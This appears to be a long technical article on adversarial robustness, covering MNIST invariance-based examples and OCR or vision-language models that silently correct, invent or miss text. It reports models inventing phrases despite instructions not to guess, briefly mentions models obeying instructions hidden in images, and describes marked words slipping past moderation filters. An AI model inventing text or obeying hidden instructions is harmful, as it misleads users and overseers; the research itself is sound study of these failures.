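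A better distance would help, but a perfectly aligned one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Someone who had such a distance could classify a new image by keeping one example of each digit and choosing the nearest. That example would always have the right label, because alignment puts it closer than any example with a wrong one. Conversely, someone who had a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

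This proof rules out only a perfectly aligned distance, which would have to place every 3 closer to the strangest-looking 3 than to a nearly identical 5. Robust training needs just a reasonable estimate of how far each image can change before people would label it differently, and an imperfect distance could provide that most of the time.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such errors on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained models to withstand fairly large changes. They measured the size of a change by L0, the number of pixels that change, and by L∞, the greatest change to any single pixel.

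Their program makes an L0 example in four steps:

1. It takes a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
2. It rotates, shifts, slants and resizes the training images by limited amounts, and keeps the version closest to the 8. In one case this is a 3.
3. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and groups them into clusters.
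4. It copies different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and uses an image generator's estimate of how plausible each result is as a digit to choose among them.

The last step avoids changes that don't alter the digit, and it halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. For L∞, the program blends the original towards a digit of another class without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

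The program searches only for images that people will label differently from the originals, without using the models under test. The researchers could therefore pay for one set of human labels and use it for every model.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a label other than the original. People agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so disagreements over the altered digits come from the alterations.

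| Attack | Images that people relabelled |
| --- | --- |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program, so the automated figures underestimate how many digits an attacker can change within that budget.

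The paper's L0 counts add up to 107 out of 100 images, with 55 given a new label, 34 keeping the old one and 18 without a consensus. The 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, although its table also has 55%. Probably 48 images met the 70% rule and 55 had a new label as their most common answer. The 2019 version has a similar gap for L∞ at 0.3, with 14 images in the text and 21% in the table. The attacks worked under either rule.

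### Which models kept the old label

The researchers then gave the relabelled images to six models and measured how often each agreed with people:

| Model | L0 | L∞ up to 0.3 | L∞ up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ up to 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
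| Adversarially trained, L2 up to 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

L0 Sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") and its black-and-white variant, Binary-ABS, are designed to withstand several kinds of change.

An asterisk means that the images lie outside the budget the defence was designed for. The model with L2 training, for example, is meant to keep its answer for changes of up to 2 in L2 distance. An L0 example changes about 25 pixels by more than half the brightness range each, so its L2 distance from the original is more than √25 × 0.5 = 2.5. Because this exceeds the budget, Tramèr and colleagues say that these images don't count as attacks on the model. Its score of 27%, compared with 80% for the undefended model, still shows that it is less responsive to meaningful changes.

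The figures without asterisks are the direct test of the trade-off. L0 Sparse agreed with people on 38% of the L0 examples, while the model with L∞ training agreed with them on none of the examples at 0.3. The second result is almost guaranteed, because a model that keeps its original answer for every change up to 0.3 has to be wrong whenever people relabel an image within that limit. The experiment proves that such images exist inside a budget that researchers had treated as safe, and that an attacker can find them.

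The comparison with the undefended model is less reliable. The 2019 version reports the same L0 scores for the same robust models, but its undefended model matched human labels on only 54% of the L0 examples and on none of the L∞ examples at 0.3. Compared with that model, ABS and the L∞-trained model did slightly better on L0, and no defence did worse on L∞. The claim that all the defences made matters worse therefore depends partly on which undefended network is used. The L∞ figures at 0.3 also come from only 21 images.

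Another experiment in the 2020 paper avoids this problem by training a single architecture with different budgets, from 0 to 0.4 for L∞. As the budget rose, the networks agreed with people less often on the relabelled images. A second series of networks, trained to withstand changes to a few pixels, showed the same pattern on the L0 examples. These series are the best evidence that robust training itself causes the errors, since the networks differ only in their training.

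They also show that the unwanted invariance extends to larger changes than the protection does. A model trained at 0.3 kept its original, correct label on 92% of images under an ordinary attack at 0.3, but on only 7% at 0.4, so the protection ended almost exactly at the training budget. But a model trained at 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one on images that people had relabelled after changes of 0.3 or more.

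### A certificate that people disagree with

Some defences come with a proof, in which the developer calculates limits on what the model can output for any change within the budget, rather than running attacks and counting failures. Zhang and colleagues certified a digit classifier this way. For at least 87% of the test images, it gives the correct label however an attacker changes the pixels, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4.

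Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 of their automated examples at 0.4, including those that people still gave the original label. It returned the original label for 96% of them, more than the certificate guaranteed, but its output matched the labels people gave the altered images for only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels for 12%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

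A model that always returned the original label, whatever the changes, would get these scores. People relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so it would match their labels on 63% and 12% respectively.

The proof is mathematically correct, but it shows only that the model's answer stays constant within the budget. Calling that answer correct assumes that the true label stays constant too. When that assumption fails, improving the proof or certifying more of the test images would only give firmer support to wrong answers.

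### Features that are too robust

A model can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still do well on ordinary tests. This may seem odd, since we would expect such a model to confuse real digits too. Tramèr and colleagues suggest two reasons why it doesn't.

First, the dataset has gaps. A model can give the same answer everywhere near each training image only if no two images with different labels are too close together. MNIST meets this condition because its makers centred and straightened the digits. Even an unlimited number of images prepared this way might never include a 3 that would become a 5 if 20 pixels changed.

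The second is that tidy data can contain a feature that predicts the label and is very hard to disturb, but that people don't use. The researchers explain this with a small mathematical model. Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1, and a list of features. Two of them matter here:

- The true feature is x₁ = z/2, so it is always +0.5 or −0.5. People label the input by its sign.
- The misleading feature x₂ is +z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.

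The constant k measures how messy the data are. Suppose k = 100 in the world at large. Then x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, which makes it practically useless. In a cleaned-up dataset, k is close to 1, and with k = 1.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

Now suppose the developer trains with a budget of 0.99 per feature, and the model learns to answer with the sign of x₂. Take an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. An attacker can reduce x₂ only to 0.01, which is still positive, so the answer stays +1. Judged by the dataset's labels, the model is 99% accurate under any attack within the budget.

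But the same budget lets the attacker subtract 0.6 from x₁, which turns 0.5 into −0.1. People now label the input −1, but the model still outputs +1. The attacker can do this to every input that the model gets right. In the remaining 1%, x₂ already gives the wrong label, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. Under attack, the model's output matches the human label 0% of the time, while the standard measure of robustness remains at 99%.

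A model trained on x₁ instead would agree with people about every input. It would score far worse on the standard measure at this budget, because the attacker can flip x₁ and the measure counts the model's correct new answer as an error. Training to minimise this measure will therefore steer the model towards x₂.

Real digits may contain features like x₂. For example, the number of bright pixels is presumably a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 if people can write with any pen at any size. But in MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well, and noise of 0.4 doesn't destroy the connection. This mechanism could also explain why the unwanted invariance extends beyond the training budget. A model trained at 0.6 in the example above might also rely on x₂, which would still withstand changes of up to 1.

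### What data augmentation fixes

If the developer knows that x₂ shouldn't matter, they can randomize it during training so that it no longer predicts the label and the model has to use x₁. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding copies of training examples, altered in ways that shouldn't change their labels.

For digits, Tramèr and colleagues applied ten random small rotations and shifts to an image at each training step, searched for the most damaging pixel noise for each version, and trained on the worst result. The rotations and shifts fill some of the gaps between classes, which makes it harder for a model to ignore large changes.

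The trained models' labels matched people's more often on the relabelled images at 0.4. The models also became harder to train as the budget grew, and from 0.25 upwards training converged only if the researchers started at 0.2 and raised the budget gradually. That difficulty is a useful warning sign, because a model should be hard to train on labels that people consider wrong. But the models trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one, so augmentation reduced the problem without solving it. It also works only for changes that the developer already knows to be harmless.

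### Do digits tell us anything about photographs?

MNIST is unusually simple, and with a budget of 0.4, every pixel can move almost halfway from black to white. Training on photographs normally uses much smaller budgets, such as 4/255 (about 0.016). A change that small is unlikely to alter the label people would give to many photographs.

In reply, Tramèr and colleagues point out that even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model on the relabelled digits. This answers only part of the objection, because those digits had changed by 0.3 or 0.4. The result shows that training against small changes can make a model less responsive to large ones, but it doesn't show that people would relabel digits after changes smaller than 0.1.

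They also cite work on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, in which changes of 25/255 per pixel reliably fooled human labellers. Two defences for the same dataset aimed for robustness to changes of 32/255, which is probably too much. Based on the argument about distances, they expect the problem to appear for larger photographs once someone trains models that withstand much larger changes, but they didn't test this.

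A different objection comes from evidence that robust training makes models respond to images more as people do. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph until the list of numbers a network computes just before its final decision nearly matched the list for a second photograph. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the original, so the network had computed nearly the same numbers for two very different pictures. With an adversarially trained network, the altered photograph came to look like the second one.

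Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the first photograph could change. The robust network's list got close to its target only when the limit was much larger than the training budget. So in this layer, robust training had removed some excessive invariance instead of adding it. They showed this mainly with example pictures and didn't ask a panel of people to label the pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues accept Engstrom and colleagues' finding but reply that it concerns internal features, while they study the model's final decision under bounded changes. A model must give the same label to two images with identical features, but it can also give the same label to images with very different features. When a 3 gains the strokes of a 5, a robust model's features may change while its label stays 3, because it was trained to give that label.

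The reply is logically sound. The two results are also compatible because Engstrom and colleagues recommend training against changes that people ignore. A perturbation budget limited to those changes lies below ε*, where the trade-off does not force invariance errors.

### Images that a model can't tell apart

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested people on model metamers. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural one. To make one, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it until the activity matches. In the visual tests, people assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

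A metamer resembles the 2018 kind of invariance-based example because it matches the original input at a chosen layer of the model, with no limit on how much the input changes. But many metamers look like noise, and if people can't label them at all, they get the label ⊥ and don't meet the narrower 2020 definition.

People did little better than chance at recognising metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks, although the networks classified them like the originals. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every visual network the researchers tried. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit, so the search for harmful changes matters. But even after adversarial training, people found metamers from the late layers harder to recognise than natural images.

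More robustness didn't reliably bring further improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. In another comparison, two networks were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers easier to recognise.

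### Final decisions on larger images

Metamers concern internal layers, so they don't show how well a robust model's final decisions match people's on images outside MNIST. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

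Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' 50% average follows from the design, because each person chose between the answers of two classifiers that disagreed, and exactly one of those answers could match the choice. The test could have shown that people consistently sided with one classifier, but none of the four stood out, even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

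Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer measure because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. As with the metamers, the more robust classifiers didn't tend to agree more closely with participants.

The 2020 definition of an invariance-based example requires starting from a natural image and staying within a set distance of it, which these pictures don't do. Reznik and colleagues stress that adversarial training directly controls a model's answers only near natural images. They tested no undefended classifiers, so their figures can't show whether the training improved or reduced agreement with people. They also describe an earlier experiment on digits and tiny photographs, in which people saw images that a robust and a non-robust model classified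 differently. People tended to agree with the robust model.

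## Do text-reading models respond to characters that people cannot decipher?

People could usually label the pictures in the experiments on digits and photographs, but enough marks can turn a word into a black smudge that people can't read. Boucher and colleagues seem to have meant this case when they warned that adversarial training could teach a model to detect characters that are "no longer human decipherable". However, the paper they cited, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, is about images that people can still recognize, but as something different. The warning therefore conflates two failures that need different tests.

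An invariance-based adversarial example needs marks that turn one character into another. A hook under a capital O might make it look like a Q, and a short bar across an l might make it look like a t. If people read the new character and the model returns the old one, the example meets the 2020 definition. The 73 marks that Boucher and colleagues used include both of these, but the researchers didn't set out to test such pairs, and whether people see a Q or a t depends on the font.

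Returning the original text from an image that people can't read at all is a different failure. The 2020 definition of invariance-based adversarial examples excludes it. A test would have to let people answer "I can't read this", then count how often the model gives a definite reading of the images they couldn't read.

In the survey by Boucher and colleagues, a few people typed "tube" for "tub", but far fewer than the 70% who had to agree in the digit experiment. However, those marks came from a search for ones that confuse a model, and a search for marks that confuse people might find many more.

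The studies of text below provide only indirect evidence, because none of them trained a model to withstand added marks.

### One word under more and more marks

In an invented example, an attacker adds marks to an image of the single word "lie", and two models read each version of the image. One model had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training in which the target was "lie" regardless of the marks.

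| Marks so far | Latest change | People read | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | lie | lie | lie |
| 1 | An accent on the e | lie | he | lie |
| 2 | A bar across the l | tie | tie | lie |
| 4 | Strokes through the i and e | "tie" or "toe", with no clear majority | to | lie |
| 12 | Strokes through every letter | nothing | ### | lie |

With one mark, the training has done what the developer wanted. With two marks, it has created an invariance-based adversarial example, and only the ordinary model agrees with people. With four, people disagree with each other, so the rule from the digit experiment would exclude the image. With 12, the adversarially trained model is reading text that people cannot read.

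The change from "lie" to "tie" is within the five-mark budget that Boucher and colleagues used. Their budget applied to a whole string, and five marks cover far more of a three-letter word than of a 20-character sentence. Twelve marks exceed that budget, but what the last row describes could still happen, because the unwanted invariance in the digit experiments extended to larger changes than the models had trained on.

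The model could arrive at "lie" in the last row in two ways. The image may still contain enough information to identify the word, since a font draws each mark in a fixed shape and a program could in principle work out what is underneath. In that case, the model reads better than people do. Or the information may be gone, and the model guesses a word that often appears in such a place, which would probably be wrong for a less common word.

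### What the surrounding words add

The digit results are most relevant to changes like "lie" to "tie", because digits and letters are both single characters. They provide little evidence about illegible text, since the researchers left out images that people couldn't label. The metamer experiments by Feather and colleagues are more relevant to illegible text, because many metamers look like noise to people. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, which is evidence against the warning, at least for pictures of objects.

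Words differ from digits because their neighbours help to predict them. A simple way to describe this is

p(t | image) ∝ p(image | t) · p(t)

Here p(t) is how likely a text t is given the words around it, and p(image | t) is how well the image fits that text. Models don't usually compute the two factors separately, but the formula shows how one can outweigh the other.

A bar drawn across the l in "He told a lie" makes the last word look like "tie". If the context makes "lie" 50 times as likely as "tie", and the image fits "tie" ten times as well as "lie", then "lie" is still five times as likely overall. Most people would probably also read "lie", because they use context too, so the model would be right to keep its answer. If the same word appeared alone on a form, the context would make neither reading more likely, so people would rely on the image and read "tie".

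Adversarial training on marks would teach the model that a bar is weak evidence of which letter it crosses. The factor of ten would shrink towards one, or even favour "lie" if most barred letters in the training images were originally an l. The model could then return "lie" on the form as well. When a word is illegible, the image fits many words about equally well, so the model can choose between them only from context.

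So a test on whole sentences could make a model look better or worse than it is. Context that happens to support the right word might hide excessive invariance, or the test might count a sensible use of context as an error. A test of single words, names and codes would separate excessive invariance from the use of context more cleanly.

### Models that correct what is on the page

Even without adversarial training, vision-language models replace some printed words with more likely ones. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, using 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page, rendered the pages in clear 9-point type, and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. They scored the output against the altered text, so changing the printed "prbolem" back to "problem" counted as an error.

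The researchers altered words by shuffling the inner letters, replacing letters at random, or swapping letters for similar-looking ones. In English, these changes raised the word error rate by less than 0.8 percentage points for two traditional OCR programs and by 0.1 to 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in OCR. The increase for general-purpose models reached 6.9 points, although Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as traditional OCR.

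Lee and colleagues then sorted the errors on shuffled words. They describe one column of their results as the share of altered words that a model restored to the original, with values of up to 58.6%. But the column has no matching category for correct transcriptions, and the paper reports elsewhere that the systems got only 0.6% to 10.4% of the shuffled words wrong. The two sets of figures fit together only if the column shows shares of errors. Multiplying them gives an estimate of how often each system restored a word:

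| System | Shuffled words it got wrong | Errors that restored the original word | Estimated share of shuffled words restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

The models therefore silently corrected a few of the misspelt words in this test but copied most of them faithfully. Correction was more frequent when the researchers highlighted one word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was. The model restored 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but none with random letters, which left no obvious word to restore. The wording of the question may explain part of the increase, because someone who asks what a word is may well want the intended word.

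All 20 restored words in the shuffled set had at most seven letters. The researchers also compared the list of numbers the model's last layer computed for each altered page with the list for the clean page. Nineteen of the 20 restorations came from the quarter of cases in which the two lists were most alike, and they made up almost one in five of the cases in that quarter.

This finding matters for adversarial training because some methods train models to make the two lists more alike. LEAF, for example, trains an encoder to give a misspelt sentence nearly the same representation as the clean one. If similar representations cause the restorations, such training should make restorations more common. Lee and colleagues showed only that similarity and restoration are correlated in one model, so this prediction still needs testing.

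For two Qwen models, an instruction to copy everything exactly and correct nothing removed roughly 30% to 50% of the errors that the alterations had added. It also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped, and neither model produced any real reasoning for the task.

A restored word resembles an invariance-based adversarial example, since the page shows one string and the model returns another that it would also have returned for the clean page. But no people took part, so the label is the string that the program drew. For shuffled letters, a careful person would probably copy that string, even though many people would read "prbolem" as "problem" at normal speed. The labels are more doubtful for the look-alike set, which includes swaps such as "rn" for "m" that the paper describes as indistinguishable at normal reading sizes.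 A person would read the original word there too, so a model that restores it agrees with the human oracle.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in older and less familiar text. They compared five open vision-language models with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters, every vision-language model's output moved further from the displayed text than either traditional system's did. They also found that similar mistakes could depend on the image to very different degrees, so an error alone doesn't show whether the model misread the letters or guessed the word.

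### Inventing text on damaged pages

Lee and colleagues kept every character legible, but in *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid or blurred characters on identity cards, receipts and similar documents, then asked models for the information. In their 400 test images, a model should copy characters that are clear, or blurred but still recognisable to a person, and leave a space for any that nobody could identify. If something covers the "ti" in "Beautiful", the right answer is "Beau", a gap and "ful", even though anyone could guess the word.

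A test of illegible text needs this kind of label. GPT-4o scored an average of 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B returned values that weren't in the image. He et al. trained the same model to judge how visible each character is and to leave gaps, which raised its score to 58.1 and barely changed its results on three ordinary OCR tests. Models can evidently learn to leave out characters they can't read, at least some of the time.

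The scores combine several kinds of error, so they don't measure how often models invented text. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters (22.8) than on degraded ones (36.1), so something other than guessing at hidden letters must explain much of its low average. The paper also reports identical results for the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which suggests a copying mistake. He and colleagues used other models to decide which characters were still visible. The rule refers to what people can recognise, but they report no reading test with people.

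Some evaluations avoid illegible text altogether. For *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tried 18 ways of degrading an image and kept five for their benchmark. They dropped pixelation, which lowered accuracy the most, because it made characters unrecognisable and the questions unanswerable. This is reasonable for a robustness test, where every question needs an answer, but it means the benchmark can't penalise a model for answering when it should have said that the text was illegible.

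### Training on text that has faded from view

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) is the closest parallel to adversarial training among these studies, because the researchers kept the original label while the image got worse. They asked people to film signs, packages and pages while walking backwards for about eight seconds. GPT-5 transcribed the sharp first frame, and the researchers used that transcript as the label for the later frames too. Over a video, the median letter height fell from 28 pixels to 10.9. The researchers then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 6,734 such frames.

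Tang and Shin acknowledge that a label may include words that a late frame no longer shows, which "would reward guessing". But on test videos with human-checked labels, both models inserted fewer extra words. The smaller model's insertions fell from 1.83 to 0.80 per word actually present, while its share of correct words rose from 57% to 70%. The larger model's insertions fell from 1.26 to 0.60, and its share of correct words rose from 61% to 70%.

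The reward explains part of this, because it falls when a model adds words that aren't in the label. Tang and Shin used it for reinforcement learning after ordinary training on the labels. The trained models also got stuck less often repeating the same text, which adds many extra words each time. So fewer insertions don't necessarily mean fewer plausible guesses. Even after training, the larger model inserted six words for every ten real ones.

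Context can't explain all of the improvement either. The researchers also drew eye-test charts, whose letters normally don't spell words. When the letters were 4 pixels high, the smaller Hawkeye model identified 48% of them and GPT-6 Astra identified 27%. On chart letters up to 7 pixels high, both Hawkeye models scored over 7 points higher than the models they started from, so they seem to have become better at reading small letters.

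The experiment did not have people read the same frames, so it can't show whether the newly correct words were legible to people, whether the model recovered them from traces too faint for human eyes, or whether it guessed well. The blur was also natural, and an attacker who chose the marks might find images that cause far more guessing.

In an older example, designers had to distort CAPTCHAs further as programs got better at solving them, until some programs read certain CAPTCHAs more reliably than many people could. CAPTCHAs often used random strings, so these programs must have relied on what was left of the letters. Their success shows that a model can learn to read past the limit of human legibility through ordinary training on distorted text, but not what such a model does once the letters are gone.

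### Text that people read and models don't

Models also fail on text that people find easy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, made two sets of images of such text. For the Chinese set, they cut up the characters of 100 four-character idioms and joined pieces of different characters into new shapes. For the English set, they split 100 eight-letter words in half and printed one half in red over the other in green, so that the "hard" and "ware" of "hardware" overlapped.

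Ten people read every item correctly. The best model result was 5.2% on the idioms and about 20% on the English words, the latter from GPT-5 with a prompt that explained how the image was made. Results varied widely by word, with models succeeding in over half of the attempts at "keyboard" but in none at "hardware". The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Newer models fail in a similar way on images with a different design. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 300 images that each contain two phrases. Thin outlines spell one phrase, and soft shading across the same letter positions spells the other. Ten people read both phrases in 96.0% of the images. At full size, every model read the outlined phrase in at least 80% of the images, but none read the shaded one in more than 1%, even when told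 to ignore the outlines.

Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels erased the outlines. Neither people nor models could then read the outlined phrase, but the models read the shaded one in 93.7% to 100% of the images. The models could therefore recognise the shaded letters, and failed to read them at full size because the outlines dominated. People can shift their attention between fine lines and broad shapes, or squint, which has much the same effect as shrinking the image.

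Asking for both phrases also led models to invent text. The models had instructions not to guess and to return one phrase if they could read only one. Gemini 3.6 Flash still returned an average of 1.87 phrases per image, but got the shaded phrase exactly right in only 0.7% of images. Some of its second phrases began with a few correct letters and continued with likely ones, but most had nothing to do with the shading. Claude Sonnet 5 returned an average of 1.02 phrases, so it nearly always omitted the second.

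A single model can therefore miss text that people can read and report text that isn't there, even in the same image. Both failures arise because the model and people rely on different evidence. The model misses legible text when it makes little use of a cue that people rely on, such as broad shading. It fills in text that people can't see when it depends on context more than the image justifies. It may also read text that is illegible to people by picking up faint traces that they overlook.

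Improvement on one side doesn't imply improvement on the other. Adversarial training on accents teaches a model to ignore certain strokes, which gives no reason to expect it to start reading shaded letters. The model might learn to return the right word for a smudge and still miss the shaded phrase. Conversely, ArmorOCR was trained on images chosen to be readable for people, so its gains don't show how it treats illegible ones.

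### When it does harm

Some systems are meant to read text that people can't. Tang and Shin want smart glasses to read distant signs and labels for people with poor sight, who benefit from a correct reading even if nobody else nearby could make out the text. Reading such text is a problem when the answer is a guess, or when the task depends on what other people saw.

Content moderators need to know what people could read. If someone posts a word so covered in marks that nobody can read it, and the model transcribes it as an insult, the platform may punish the writer for a word that no reader saw. If the model guessed from context, the writer may never have typed that word.

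An invariance-based adversarial example can help an attacker get past moderation. Someone could write "slupid" with a bar across the l so that people read "stupid". A model that ignores such marks returns "slupid", which may pass a filter. Silent correction could help moderation in this case, because a model that tends to replace misspellings with likely words might return "stupid".

A system that reads text no user can see may also act on it. İncidelen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed instructions hidden in images.

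When models transcribe records, the main danger is that they invent a word that looks as reliable as the rest. He and colleagues give the example of a prescription on which the unit of a dose is clear but its frequency isn't. A pharmacist would know to check a gap in the transcription but would have no cue to check an invented "twice daily". *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, argues that high scores on clean, modern pages may partly reflect a model's skill at predicting language, which can become a liability on badly damaged pages.

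Names, account numbers and product codes are hard to infer from context, and errors in them are hard to notice. Lee and colleagues tested this with 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. Qwen3-VL-4B, working directly from the page images, got an F1 score of 35%, which reflects both missed and wrong codes. When the traditional OCR program docTR transcribed the pages first and a language model picked out the codes, the score was 96%. However, Qwen3.5-4B scored 94% from the images alone, so working directly from images doesn't always lead to a low score.

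## How can training be held to what people can still read?

Adversarial training goes wrong when the correct reading of an image changes but the training target stays the same. A developer can leave such images out of training, label them with what people now read, or train the model to report that it can't read them. All three options require information about what people read, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't collect.

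To exclude such images, the developer would limit the perturbation set to marked strings that people still read as the original text, then search and train as before. The hard part is finding out which strings people still read that way.

### Measuring legibility

The direct method is to render strings with one mark, two marks and so on, ask people to type what they see, and set the perturbation budget at the point where the share of correct answers drops below a chosen level, such as 95%. The survey by Boucher and colleagues doesn't report how this share changes with the number of marks. Each string needs a fair number of readers, because if 19 out of 20 people read it correctly, the true rate could still be as low as 75%.

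A limit for each character is better than one limit for every string, since five marks may be spread over a sentence or piled on one letter. With 52 English letters and 73 marks, there are 3,796 ways to put one mark on one letter. If ten readers judged each combination, their 37,960 judgements would take about 21 hours at two seconds apiece. It is therefore practical to test whether a bar across an l looks like a t in a given font. But there are about 140,000 ways to put two marks on one letter, even ignoring their order, and each new font would need its own judgements.

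### Predicting legibility

A developer who can't test every combination can train a model to predict how people would judge legibility. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, did this for look-alike characters. They replaced some of the letters in 7,600 common English words with similar characters from over 100 scripts. Annotators saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and picked the more legible one or said that both or neither were legible. Later rounds paired versions that were closer in difficulty, to collect more cases near the limit of legibility. The dataset, LEGIT, contains 21,660 pairs, which yield 29,630 labels of single versions as legible or illegible.

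The best predictor uses the image encoder from TrOCR. It receives an image of the altered word next to the original and returns a score s, with positive scores meaning "legible". When annotators preferred version 1 to version 2, training minimised

−log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred version has a much higher score. A similar loss trains the predictor on the legible and illegible labels.

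The predictor picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time. When it classified a word as legible, it was right 91% of the time, and it identified 90% of the legible words, for an F1 of 0.91. F1 fell to 0.73 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, which are the words for which a developer most needs a reliable answer.

The overall score is also less impressive than it looks. The predictor's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 70% of the test words were legible, so a program that always answered "legible" would have an F1 of about 0.8. The paper's table lists 0.68 for that baseline, but this seems to be its accuracy, as the paper's text says. The same three figures imply that the predictor labeled nearly one in five illegible words as legible.

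Even so, it is a much better guide than counting changes. A simple model given only the number of changed letters and the result's distance from the original matched the researchers' judgements of legibility 56.7% of the time. This is good evidence against using a fixed number of changes as the limit.

Adversarial training could discard every candidate whose legibility score falls below a threshold. This filter could also allow larger changes than a small fixed budget would. Seth and colleagues replaced every letter in a paragraph, kept the versions that the predictor rated legible, and got text that looked easier to read than the output of VIPER, an older random attack.

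A more serious gap in LEGIT is that annotators judged whether they could read a word but didn't type what it was. If "man" becomes "ban", someone who hasn't seen the original will call it legible. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters to reduce this problem, but longer words can still be confused, such as "hire" and "fire". Annotators can therefore label an invariance-based adversarial example "legible". LEGIT also contains only one-for-one replacements, drawn in a single font and shown without context. To cover combining marks, a developer would have to collect new data and ask people to transcribe it.

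### Pairs with different correct readings

A contrasting pair consists of two nearly identical images with different correct transcriptions, such as "pena" and "peña". The developer trains on both and adds up the losses:

L(f_θ(R(x)), t) + L(f_θ(R(x′)), t′)

A model that ignores the tilde gets at least one of the two wrong, so it must learn to use the tilde to lower the total. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* mentions a similar idea for ordinary documents, in which people changed a text's meaning with as few edits as possible.

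Real accents don't need human labeling, because a program can search a dictionary for words that differ only by a mark, then render both. The program must also stop the adversarial search from turning one word into the other while keeping the old target, or the model will be trained to read the same word in two different ways. For misleading marks, such as the bar that turns "lie" into "tie", people have to confirm the new reading. The pairs should also appear as single words, because a sentence may reveal the answer.

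Nobody has tested contrasting pairs on a model trained to withstand combining marks. Lee and colleagues found a link between silent corrections and similar internal representations, which gives the method some indirect support. Contrasting pairs should push those representations apart, but it's unknown whether this would stop the corrections.

The method covers only the pairs that someone includes. On digits, random rotations and shifts were similarly limited, reducing excessive invariance without removing it. Some pairs also don't belong in training. In small print, for example, training on a pair that differs only by "m" and "rn" would reward the model for detecting a difference that readers miss.

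### Training a model to abstain

If people can't read an image, the developer can train the model to output a gap, as He and colleagues did with damaged documents, or a marker for "illegible". In adversarial training, the developer would add images that a panel of readers couldn't decipher.

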